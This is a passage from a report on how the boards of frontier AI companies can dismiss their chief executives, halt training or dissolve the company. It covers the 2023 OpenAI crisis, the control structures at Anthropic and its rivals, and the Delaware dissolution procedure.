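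A threat of mass resignation is usually weak, because people need salaries and a team that scatters loses much of its value. Microsoft solved both problems by offering to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work together under the chief executive the board had dismissed.

OpenAI's staff could also have continued much of the same work at Microsoft. In a filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers describe a 2023 agreement that gave Microsoft rights to all the intellectual property OpenAI developed before or during the agreement's term, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outperforms people across most work. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI used to develop its models. Staff who moved there would have had access to both, while OpenAI's directors would have depended for computing on the company that had just hired their staff. The move would also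 have shifted the work from a charity's control to an ordinary corporation's.

The board had no successor whom the staff would accept. Murati seemed the obvious choice because she ran research, product and safety and had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that he was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her and others. But according to Toner, Murati told the directors that she didn't want the interim post unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought only Murati could do that, by telling her team what she had told the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Shear, who replaced her, lacked her standing with the staff. Murati called him "rando twitch guy" in her messages to Altman,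 and the employees complained in their letter that replacing her had been against the company's interests.

The directors gave the staff almost nothing to counter Altman's account. According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that they gave him little justification either, beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Employees had to weigh one vague sentence from directors they rarely saw against phone calls from leaders they worked with every day. The directors did have specific complaints, but much of their evidence was Murati's screenshots. Publishing these would have exposed Murati, whom they had just put in charge and who showed no sign of wanting to speak up herself.

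The board had prepared almost nobody for the dismissal. Brockman said that Murati was the only member of management who knew in advance. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and he testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He made that criticism in answer to questions from OpenAI's own lawyer, but events support it.

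The directors had a reason for secrecy, though. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have found a way to end the discussions, warning investors and senior staff would have risked tipping him off. Nadella took Altman's side as soon as the news broke, and a confidential call to Microsoft a week earlier could easily have reached Altman the same day. Secrecy let the directors get the decision through, but it left them without the allies they needed to make it last.

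### Why the directors acted

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. She attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour, rather than to a single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She had given some of this account on a podcast in 2024.

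Asked about particular incidents in her deposition, McCauley agreed that six had contributed:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the directors that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which they came to believe was untrue.
- He did not disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety review it was supposed to have.
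- He did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT. Toner learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He falsely claimed that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need a safety review.

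Toner also described matters affecting the directors' independence. Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had not told the board, on which he sat as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in the company. In April 2023 he suggested that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest, and Brockman then gave a different reason. Toner concluded that the two were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Altman also proposed a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a former congressman who was expected to rejoin the board, and dropped the idea when three directors objected.

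Some of the evidence the directors relied on was weak. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo rested on screenshots from Murati. Sutskever never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute, what he had told Altman. He also repeated, without checking, Murati's accounts of why Altman had left the start-up incubator Y Combinator and why Brockman had left the payments company Stripe. His memo suggested other people the board might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

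The directors still have a case despite the weak items. Toner and McCauley had seen several of the other incidents themselves, including the surprise launch of ChatGPT and the dispute over the fund. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that a charity's board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts. If they were true, the directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman but should have questioned Kwon first.

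### Breakdown of trust or fear about safety

After Altman returned, Taylor and Summers oversaw the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

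This fits the sworn testimony. Three of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews, but her complaint was that the board could not oversee safety if it could not believe the chief executive. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, adding that the stakes for safety were about to get much higher. She did not describe a model that the directors thought was about to hurt people. Murati described her own worries as entirely about management.

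McCauley also had doubts about Taylor and Summers, who were in charge of the review. Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the crisis, and she recalled Taylor mentioning how long he had known Altman. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question the independence of either man. A reader who shares McCauley's doubts might set aside the finding that Altman's conduct did not require removal. The finding about the directors' motives is harder to dismiss, because the directors describe their motives in much the same way.

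The directors were therefore trying to make sure they would hear the truth if a safety crisis came, not responding to a crisis like the one the four directors face in the first section.

### Whether the board wanted to close the company

The directors' actions suggest that they meant to keep OpenAI running, contrary to a popular account in which fear of AI led them to try to shut it down. On the first day they appointed an interim chief executive, announced a search for a permanent one and predicted "a seamless transition". Two days later they recruited Shear. A merger with Anthropic would have ended OpenAI's independence but kept its models in use and its staff at work under other leaders. No witness has described a proposal to dissolve the company or stop training.

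The story rests mostly on a remark by Toner. At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, and said she had put it even more directly than that. She was disputing the executives' argument, not proposing to destroy the company or saying that the time had come to do so.

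That weekend Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. Her description evidently did not reflect their settled view, because the employees' letter moved them to give way less than two days after it appeared.

Toner's answer was a sound reading of OpenAI's founding documents. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A charity that makes such promises has to accept that its mission might require it to shut down. Sutskever agreed in principle, testifying that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that in November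 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

The employees rejected the idea because they saw no such circumstances. In their letter they accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", and they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Those who did worry about safety also objected because, as Campbell said in court, OpenAI's people would go on building the same technology at Microsoft if the company fell apart. The investors objected because they had paid for shares that would become worthless.

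Campbell's argument is the strongest against what Toner said. A company's collapse makes the world safer only if its dangerous work stops or passes to someone more careful. Neither was likely by Monday, after Microsoft had offered every OpenAI employee a job.

### What another board should expect

Altman lost his post as soon as the four directors had signed, without a court order, but they could keep him out for only about five days. He later said that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure", California Insider reports.

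This case shows that a board's dismissal of a chief executive can fail even when the vote is valid and no investor can remove the directors. One case is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

Several causes of the failure were particular to this board, and a better-prepared one could avoid them. It could hire an outside investigator to interview witnesses before the vote, write a statement that names specific incidents, and make sure its choice for interim chief executive has agreed to defend the decision to the staff. OpenAI's directors were also unlucky that a share sale was pending and that the company depended on one partner that had the money, the computers and rights to the technology. A developer with several smaller partners would be less exposed to any one of them.

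Other causes would affect almost any frontier AI developer. Its employees own valuable shares, its competitors want to hire them, and its chief executive knows the staff far better than part-time directors do. Directors who consult widely before a dismissal also risk warning the person they mean to dismiss. They can reduce that risk by preparing routinely, for example by agreeing on an emergency successor every year, so that preparation does not suggest a dismissal is planned.

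Fried and Reiter (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they argue that directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission may do too much as well as too little, and may harm both. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board's chair announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Unilever, which controlled the operations, responded in 2022 by giving the distributor everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

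In both cases, the directors had authority over the mission, but someone else controlled what the business needed to run and used that control to get around them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* is less convincing in its view that OpenAI's directors defeated their own purpose. It points out that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start possible competitors. Campbell also testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, and that OpenAI dissolved two of its safety teams in 2024. But she had already seen the company shift from research towards products during her years there, and nobody can say whether those teams would have survived if the board had not dismissed Altman.

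In a real safety crisis the directors might have more support. In November 2023 they could give the staff only complaints about a popular chief executive, not evidence of a dangerous model. Evidence that a model could kill people would probably win over many of the researchers who signed the letter, and perhaps some investors. But Campbell's worry would remain if another company were ready to hire the other staff and continue the work.

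## Who can remove the leaders of each developer today

At every developer described here, a majority of the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Whether the dismissal lasts depends largely on who can replace those directors. At OpenAI a charity can do so, at Anthropic a trust can replace most of them, and at Meta the chief executive can replace them himself.

### OpenAI

The board of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company, can dismiss Sam Altman. If it refuses, the OpenAI Foundation's board can use the Foundation's special voting rights to replace the company's directors with people who will. Each step takes a majority of the directors present at a meeting, unless the bylaws require more, and investors have no vote in either.

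OpenAI's two boards have mostly the same members, and Altman sat on both when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board.

Kolter and Christiano could still decide whether Altman is dismissed. Suppose the Foundation's nine directors are those two and the seven members of the company's board. Dismissing Altman at the company takes four of the seven votes. If only three of the seven want him gone, they lose there, but with Kolter and Christiano they have five of the nine votes at the Foundation. Those five could then remove the company directors who disagreed and appoint replacements who would vote to dismiss him.

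In practice, three directors would have to act against four people they work with all the time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe. The research suggests that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep commercial motives from taking over, but two directors out of a whole board provide little separation.

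Only a later majority of the Foundation's board could lawfully reverse the dismissal. Nobody could outvote OpenAI's directors in 2023 either, but the staff and Microsoft forced them to take Altman back within five days.

OpenAI is reportedly considering a stock market listing in 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Selling shares to the public would not in itself weaken the Foundation, because the buyers would get no right to elect directors. But the Foundation could lose power if OpenAI obtained changes to the October 2025 agreement before listing. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that if the structure depressed the company's valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the agreement.

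### Anthropic's seven directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file before selling shares to the public, the company describes five classes of stock:

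| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no general vote |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
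| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on a few limited matters |

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. The Trust and Founder LLC hold one share each, and between them they can choose the whole board.

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on its own (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The trustees also cannot order a halt, because Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To do either, they have to work through the directors they choose.

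Six weeks before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) set out who held each board seat. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected.

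If all seven seats are filled, the Trust's four directors can dismiss Dario Amodei over the objections of the other three. With one of the Trust's seats empty, a motion still needs four votes if all six remaining directors attend, so the Trust's other directors, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, would have to win over Razavi or one of the Amodeis. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, except, on loops' reading, when he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own job would surely count as a conflict, but preventing him from breaking the tie wouldn't help the three, because a tied motion fails anyway.

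The Trust can fix this by filling the seat. Leaving it empty for months was careless at best, because without that director the Trust can't remove the chief executive on its own.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings is the lead independent director. All three owe their seats to the Trust. A worried employee could take evidence to the committee or to Hastings, and if they found it convincing, they could call for a board vote.

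If the directors did not act, the employee could go to the trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They can remove a Trust-elected director who refuses to act and elect someone who will. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know how many trustees must agree. If a simple majority is enough, three trustees could start the process of dismissing the head of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

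The trustees may also get a warning from the company. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, which analyses an earlier version of the charter, mentions five days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. The trustees could replace directors in five days if they had candidates ready, but probably not otherwise.

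### How the founders could respond

Founder LLC cannot reverse a dismissal by removing the Trust's directors, because its 50.1% does not count in their election. It can keep Amodei on the board as one of the other three directors. The seven co-founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

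Four of Amodei's co-founders could take away his board seat and choose all three directors outside the Trust's control. But by the same count, they would still need a vote from one of the Trust's directors to dismiss him as chief executive.

The founders might instead try to change the bylaws, which Delaware stockholders can generally amend by majority vote. Bylaws can require more than a simple majority of directors for a decision, so a new bylaw might, for example, require six directors to approve the dismissal of a chief executive. National Amusements, which controlled the broadcaster CBS, used this kind of defence in 2018, when CBS's directors planned to issue shares that would have ended that control. It changed the bylaws to require the approval of 90% of the directors, and CBS dropped the plan in a settlement.

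The Trust would have a good argument against such a bylaw. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* concludes that under the earlier charter Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers while the Class T stock existed. If the listed company's charter contains the same protection, a court might well strike down a bylaw that left the Trust's majority unable to act. But the lawsuit would take time, and nobody could be sure who was chief executive until a judge ruled.

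A board would worry more about the jobs the founders hold. Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Sam McCandlish is chief architect, and Chris Olah leads interpretability, the study of how models work inside. If they left with Amodei, the board would lose many of the people it needed to halt a model safely or keep the company running.

The founders would not quickly lose their votes if they left. According to Libnanews, the Class F share begins to lapse only when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. The company then takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. The whole process takes 540 days, or about 18 months, which is far longer than any likely crisis.

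Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The Trust keeps its right to appoint directors if Class T outlasts Class F. But unless the charter also preserves its right to remove them without cause, the trustees might have to wait for a term to end to replace a director they regret appointing.

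### Whether investors can still abolish the Trust

An investor override lets a large enough majority of stockholders change or abolish a body that protects a company's mission. Anthropic had one when it created the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the override as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. Reports before the listing put the required majority at 85%.

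*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that this rule may leave the Trust with little real power, and that outsiders cannot tell because they do not know the rule's terms. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees would in effect keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it.

In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter. The charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. loops inferred that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

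It is unclear whether the 85% rule survived the listing. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for changing the Class T arrangement, but does not give a threshold. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist, or passes to someone not bound by the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". These plans suggest that the Trust can still lose its power, though not necessarily through an investor vote.

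If the rule did survive, the listing probably changed who can use it. After the offering, each of the seven co-founders has about 1.6% of all votes through personal Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or roughly 11% together. Founder LLC's 50.1% brings their total to about 61%. If the override counts all votes this way, investors cannot reach 85% without the founders, who would need about three-fifths of the remaining votes to reach it.

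The founders could also block an override that counted only Class A shares, because they own about 22% of that class. They might be unable to block one that also counted business partners' non-voting shares, because they own only about 10% of the whole company. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion.

Under the first method of counting, the founders are therefore well placed to use a rule that the Trust's designers meant for investors in general. If the Trust dismissed Amodei, his co-founders and the big investors might oppose it together. A vote would probably take weeks, because a listed company has to give its stockholders notice and information first, and a halt could stay in force in the meantime. Anthropic could end much of this uncertainty by publishing the trust agreement.

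### Companies whose founders control the votes

Under Anthropic's new dual-class structure, the founders share control with a trust. No comparable body elects the directors of the older technology companies Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns most of a class of shares that carry ten votes each, which gives him around 60% of the votes. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them and have the new directors reappoint him, so no internal body can take away his control. Outside investors' votes achieve little. Meta resisted activist stockholders for years when they raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according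 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can replace him without a board vote. Alphabet's directors can dismiss Pichai. Removing the person who runs the AI work is therefore legally easier at Google than at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If they both want the work to continue, nobody inside the company can take control away from them.

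xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times, and he is also its chief executive. Directors who acted against him would be acting against the person whose votes they need to stay in office.

A board under such a controller could dismiss him and order a training run to stop at the same meeting. If the staff obeyed, the run would stay idle until he installed a new board, which might be enough time to show the evidence to a government. The directors could also try, as CBS's board did, to end his majority by issuing new voting shares. Delaware judges closely scrutinize directors who interfere with stockholders' voting power, but a credible threat of mass death would be a far better reason than CBS had.

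### The argument that mission guardians do too little

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who can override a company's investors for the sake of its mission and answer only to themselves. The Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees fit that description. Critics disagree about whether such people are too weak or too dangerous.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, which predicts that companies will abandon their social commitments over time even if many of their owners share them. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute more and raise profits offers the stockholders a high price for their shares. A stockholder with a few shares knows that one decision will not settle the outcome, so they feel no responsibility for the pollution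 and sell. Directors who foresee such a bid increase pollution themselves to keep their jobs.

One remedy, which OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted, is to move power from stockholders to a foundation or another protected body. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the two companies were guarding against the wrong people, because they also gave large stakes in their future profits to employees and technology companies, which it calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders can press for profit without voting as stockholders, because a frontier AI developer depends on them for scarce talent and computing power.

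Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the directors they elect can have one. Financial Express reports that Hastings has 9,410 shares of restricted stock, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and that a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more. It also reports a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. Hastings is a billionaire, so his own shares are unlikely to sway him. Still, trustees who want directors with no stake in the share price have to look for them deliberately.

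The rules for suing the trustees also favor profit. The Trust's legal advisers have said that both the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust agreement in court. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that these groups might sue trustees who cost them money, but are unlikely to sue trustees who let a dangerous and profitable activity continue.

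A defender of guardians can reply that they have to act only once, in an emergency, and that years of commercial compromise over products do not prove they would fail then. The 2023 dismissal supports this reply better than it supports the theory that guardians drift along with their superstakeholders. OpenAI's directors openly defied their superstakeholders in that case, although they lost the fight that followed.

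The theory describes the aftermath better, because most of the new directors came from top positions in government and the technology industry. Anthropic's Trust has likewise chosen three senior figures from business and government, none of whom made a career in AI safety. They may be excellent at running a large company in a crisis, but they would depend heavily on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. The drift argument is strongest when applied to the choice of directors, because a board can become less likely to act without anyone breaking a rule or abandoning the mission.

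### The argument that they do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little. They also describe the opposite failure, in which guardians harm both the investors and their own mission. They call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

The main example is Unilever's dispute over ice-cream sales in Israel with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who chose their own successors. The two sides had settled their disagreements in private for about two decades before that dispute.

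After the directors made their opposition to the sales public in 2021, several American states sold Unilever securities, opponents organised boycotts and an activist investor intervened. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Because Unilever then let the sales continue permanently, the directors had harmed investors and also defeated their own purpose. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice-cream business into a separate company. (Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.)

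Fried and Reiter trace the problem to incentives. A board that serves investors can tie a manager's pay to the share price, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward a guardian for it. Nobody can dismiss guardians who misjudge the mission, either. Other companies with unusual owners avoid the conflict. Some, like Patagonia, have no outside investors, and others, like the drug company Novo Nordisk, have an owner whose mission fits with making money.

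Fried and Reiter see Anthropic's override, which they call a "kill switch", as a sensible answer to this danger because it lets a large majority of investors end a disastrous guardianship and so limits their losses. They concede that guardians whom investors can dismiss are also less able to protect the public. OpenAI's investors have no such override, and Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will give guardians that much protection in future.

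The best answer to Fried and Reiter is that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI failed because others controlled operations, not because the guardians had too much power. More power over operations might have prevented the second problem, the defeat of the mission. Two cases cannot show which explanation is right, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether strongly protected guardians at OpenAI are good for society.

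A loss to investors does not show that a guardian has failed. If a model threatens to kill people, stopping it will probably be very expensive, and the guardians exist to accept that expense. Investors' power to override the guardians is most dangerous then, because they have the strongest reason to use it just after losing a great deal of money. The power would be safer if it took effect only after several months, or if it could not undo a halt already in force. Investors could then remove reckless guardians without being able to restart a dangerous model right away.

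Fried and Reiter also argue that guardians at one or two companies do little good, because other developers will take over any profitable work the guardians give up. This is a serious objection to relying on guardians alone, but it does not apply when the danger lies in a model that only one company has trained.

### Preparing a removal that lasts

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had the votes to remove the chief executive, but no interim replacement whom the staff would follow. A board that wants to be able to use its power of removal needs to name a successor in advance. At Anthropic the obvious internal candidates are Amodei's co-founders, who might refuse the job or continue the work that the board wanted to stop. The directors could instead choose another senior executive, or one of themselves, to serve for the first few months. That person should have authority over the computers from the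 first hour and should already know the people who operate them.

A committee of independent directors usually plans a CEO's succession. Because the Trust controls Anthropic's board, Nasdaq's rules exempt the company from having an independent nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, KSL reports. The Trust's directors could hardly discuss replacing her brother, CEO Dario Amodei, there, but they could ask the full board to give succession planning to the safety and risk committee. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano could lead succession planning at the Foundation.

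The directors also need a lawyer who does not report to the chief executive. A company's general counsel normally does, and the outside firms that handle its financing have an interest in staying on good terms with management. Directors or trustees can hire their own lawyer in advance, with a budget that management cannot cut off. That lawyer can confirm how many votes each step needs, draft the resolutions, advise on who has a conflict of interest, and record how the directors weighed stockholders' losses against the danger. At Anthropic, the lawyer should also find out whether the investor override still exists and be ready to ask a court to block a hostile bylaw.

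Directors should also draft the public explanation before the vote. A listed American company has four business days to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that its chief executive has left, and its share price will move long before then. The explanation should contain enough evidence for a sceptical engineer to check it. If publishing the evidence would reveal how to misuse a model, the board can instead show it to an outside evaluator who is willing to confirm it publicly. Directors should get witnesses' consent beforehand or find documents that do not expose them.

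Staff should know long before a crisis who can dismiss the chief executive, on what grounds, and who takes over. New employees could learn this in their first week, along with how to reach the safety committee directly. Staff also need to know in advance what happens to their pay and shares during a halt. Otherwise they will hear it from the dismissed chief executive or a competitor who wants to hire them. The board could rehearse the handover once a year by having the successor run the company for a day and having the engineers confirm that they would take the successor's instructions.

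## Closing the company: the legal steps and the fate of the model weights

If directors decide that nobody could run the company safely, they may want to close it instead of looking for another chief executive. "Shutdown" can refer to four different acts, and a board can carry out some without the others.

| Act | What it stops | Whose approval it needs | Whether a later board can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
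| Ending frontier training | Work on more capable models | The board's | Yes, by a vote |
| Withdrawing products | Customers' use of existing models | The board's | Yes, while the company has the weights |
| Dissolving the company | The company's business | The board's and the stockholders' | Once it has taken effect, only if the stockholders agree |
| Destroying the weights | Use of that model, if no other copy exists | Probably the board's alone | No, except by training the model again |

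Section 271 of the Delaware Code, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, also gives stockholders a vote when a company sells, leases or exchanges all or substantially all of its assets. It does not mention destroying assets, so the board can probably order that without a stockholder vote.

A board that stops training and withdraws every product has closed the business in practice. The company still exists, so it can keep paying its safety researchers and keep the weights secure. Dissolution makes the closure harder to reverse, because a dissolved company has no legal power to resume its business, and reviving it takes another stockholder vote. But a dissolved company has to dispose of its property, including the weights. Directors who fear their model should therefore settle what will happen to the weights before they call a vote on dissolution.

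### From the board's vote to the last payment

Under section 275 of the Delaware Code, a majority of the whole board must vote for dissolution at a meeting called for that purpose. On a board of seven, that takes four votes, no matter how many directors attend.

The company then notifies every stockholder who can vote and holds a meeting. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve the dissolution, so unvoted shares count as votes against it. The board's resolution may allow the directors to abandon the dissolution even after the stockholders have approved it. Directors who expect opponents to replace them could leave that clause out, but then they could not easily call off the dissolution if the danger proved smaller than they thought.

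After the vote, the company settles its state franchise taxes and files a certificate of dissolution with Delaware's Secretary of State. It continues to exist for three years, or longer if the Court of Chancery orders, so that it can bring and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what remains. It cannot carry on its old business, so it could not train another model. Serving a hospital for a few weeks while the hospital switches to another supplier would probably be allowed as part of closing gradually.

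The company pays creditors before stockholders. Under section 280, it can write to every known claimant and publish a notice in newspapers, giving people at least 60 days to submit their claims. If it rejects a claim, the claimant has 120 days to sue. Some contracts, such as a guarantee of someone else's debt, may produce a claim only later. The company offers those claimants security, for example by setting aside money in case the claim falls due.

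The company must also ask the Court of Chancery how much to hold back for pending lawsuits and for claims that nobody has made yet. The reserve for unmade claims must cover those likely to arise within five years of dissolution, based on facts the company knows. The court can extend that period to as long as ten years. It may also appoint a guardian to represent the people who might bring these claims.

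Reserving money for claims could be the most expensive step for a company that closes because its model is dangerous. Its directors will have recorded in their minutes why they think the model could kill people. If the weights have leaked, or a copy may still be running, claimants can use those minutes to ask for a reserve larger than the company's cash. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

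Suppose a listed developer takes 60 days to prepare its documents, give notice and hold the stockholder meeting, and another 10 days to write to its creditors. Section 275 sets no notice period, so Delaware's general rule of 10 to 60 days' notice for stockholder meetings applies.

| Day | Step | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The board votes to dissolve the company and orders training to stop | The board's choice |
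| 60 | Stockholders approve, and the company files its certificate | Assumption |
| 70 | The company publishes its notice and writes to known claimants | Assumption |
| 130 | Earliest deadline the company can set for claims | 60 days after the notice |
| 220 | Last day to reject a claim that arrived on the deadline | 90 days after the claim arrived |
| 340 | Last day for that claimant to sue | 120 days after the rejection |
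| 370 | Earliest payment to stockholders | 150 days after the last rejection |
| About 1,155 | The company ceases to exist, unless the court extends its life | 3 years after dissolution |
| About 1,886 to 3,712 | The reserve for unmade claims runs out, and stockholders receive what is left of it | 5 to 10 years after dissolution |

Training can stop on the first day, or within about nine days if the work goes as slowly as it did at OpenAI in July. The last payment comes between five and ten years later, if the court keeps the reserve in place for the whole period. By then the company would normally no longer exist, and a trust or similar body would hold the money. A large lawsuit could cause further delay.

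An unlisted developer such as OpenAI could shorten the first 60 days, because Delaware law generally lets stockholders approve a proposal by signing written consents instead of holding a meeting.

Directors can also skip the notices and the court petition and write their own plan for paying claims under section 281(b), with a reserve for those likely to arise within ten years. This is simpler, but stockholders lose a protection they have under the longer procedure, which bars anyone from filing a new lawsuit over the money stockholders received once three years have passed since dissolution. Directors who comply with either procedure are not personally liable to the company's claimants. A board that expects enormous claims would be wise to use the court procedure.

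### When a charity closes

Section 276 lets a majority of the directors in office dissolve a charity that has no voting members. The charity still pays its debts. The remaining assets stay committed to charitable purposes and normally pass to another charity with similar aims, so nobody can take them as profit. Charity law and the charity's own documents override Delaware's rules on distributing money to members where they conflict.

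If a charity owned a frontier model outright, its directors could more easily seal the weights or give them to a research institute, because no stockholder could demand their market value, although creditors still could.

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors want to close OpenAI, they have to do it through the operating company. That company is a separate corporation and would carry on under its existing board if the Foundation dissolved. The Foundation's shares would have to go to another charity, and its directors would have given up the best position from which to stop the work.

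### Who could block a dissolution

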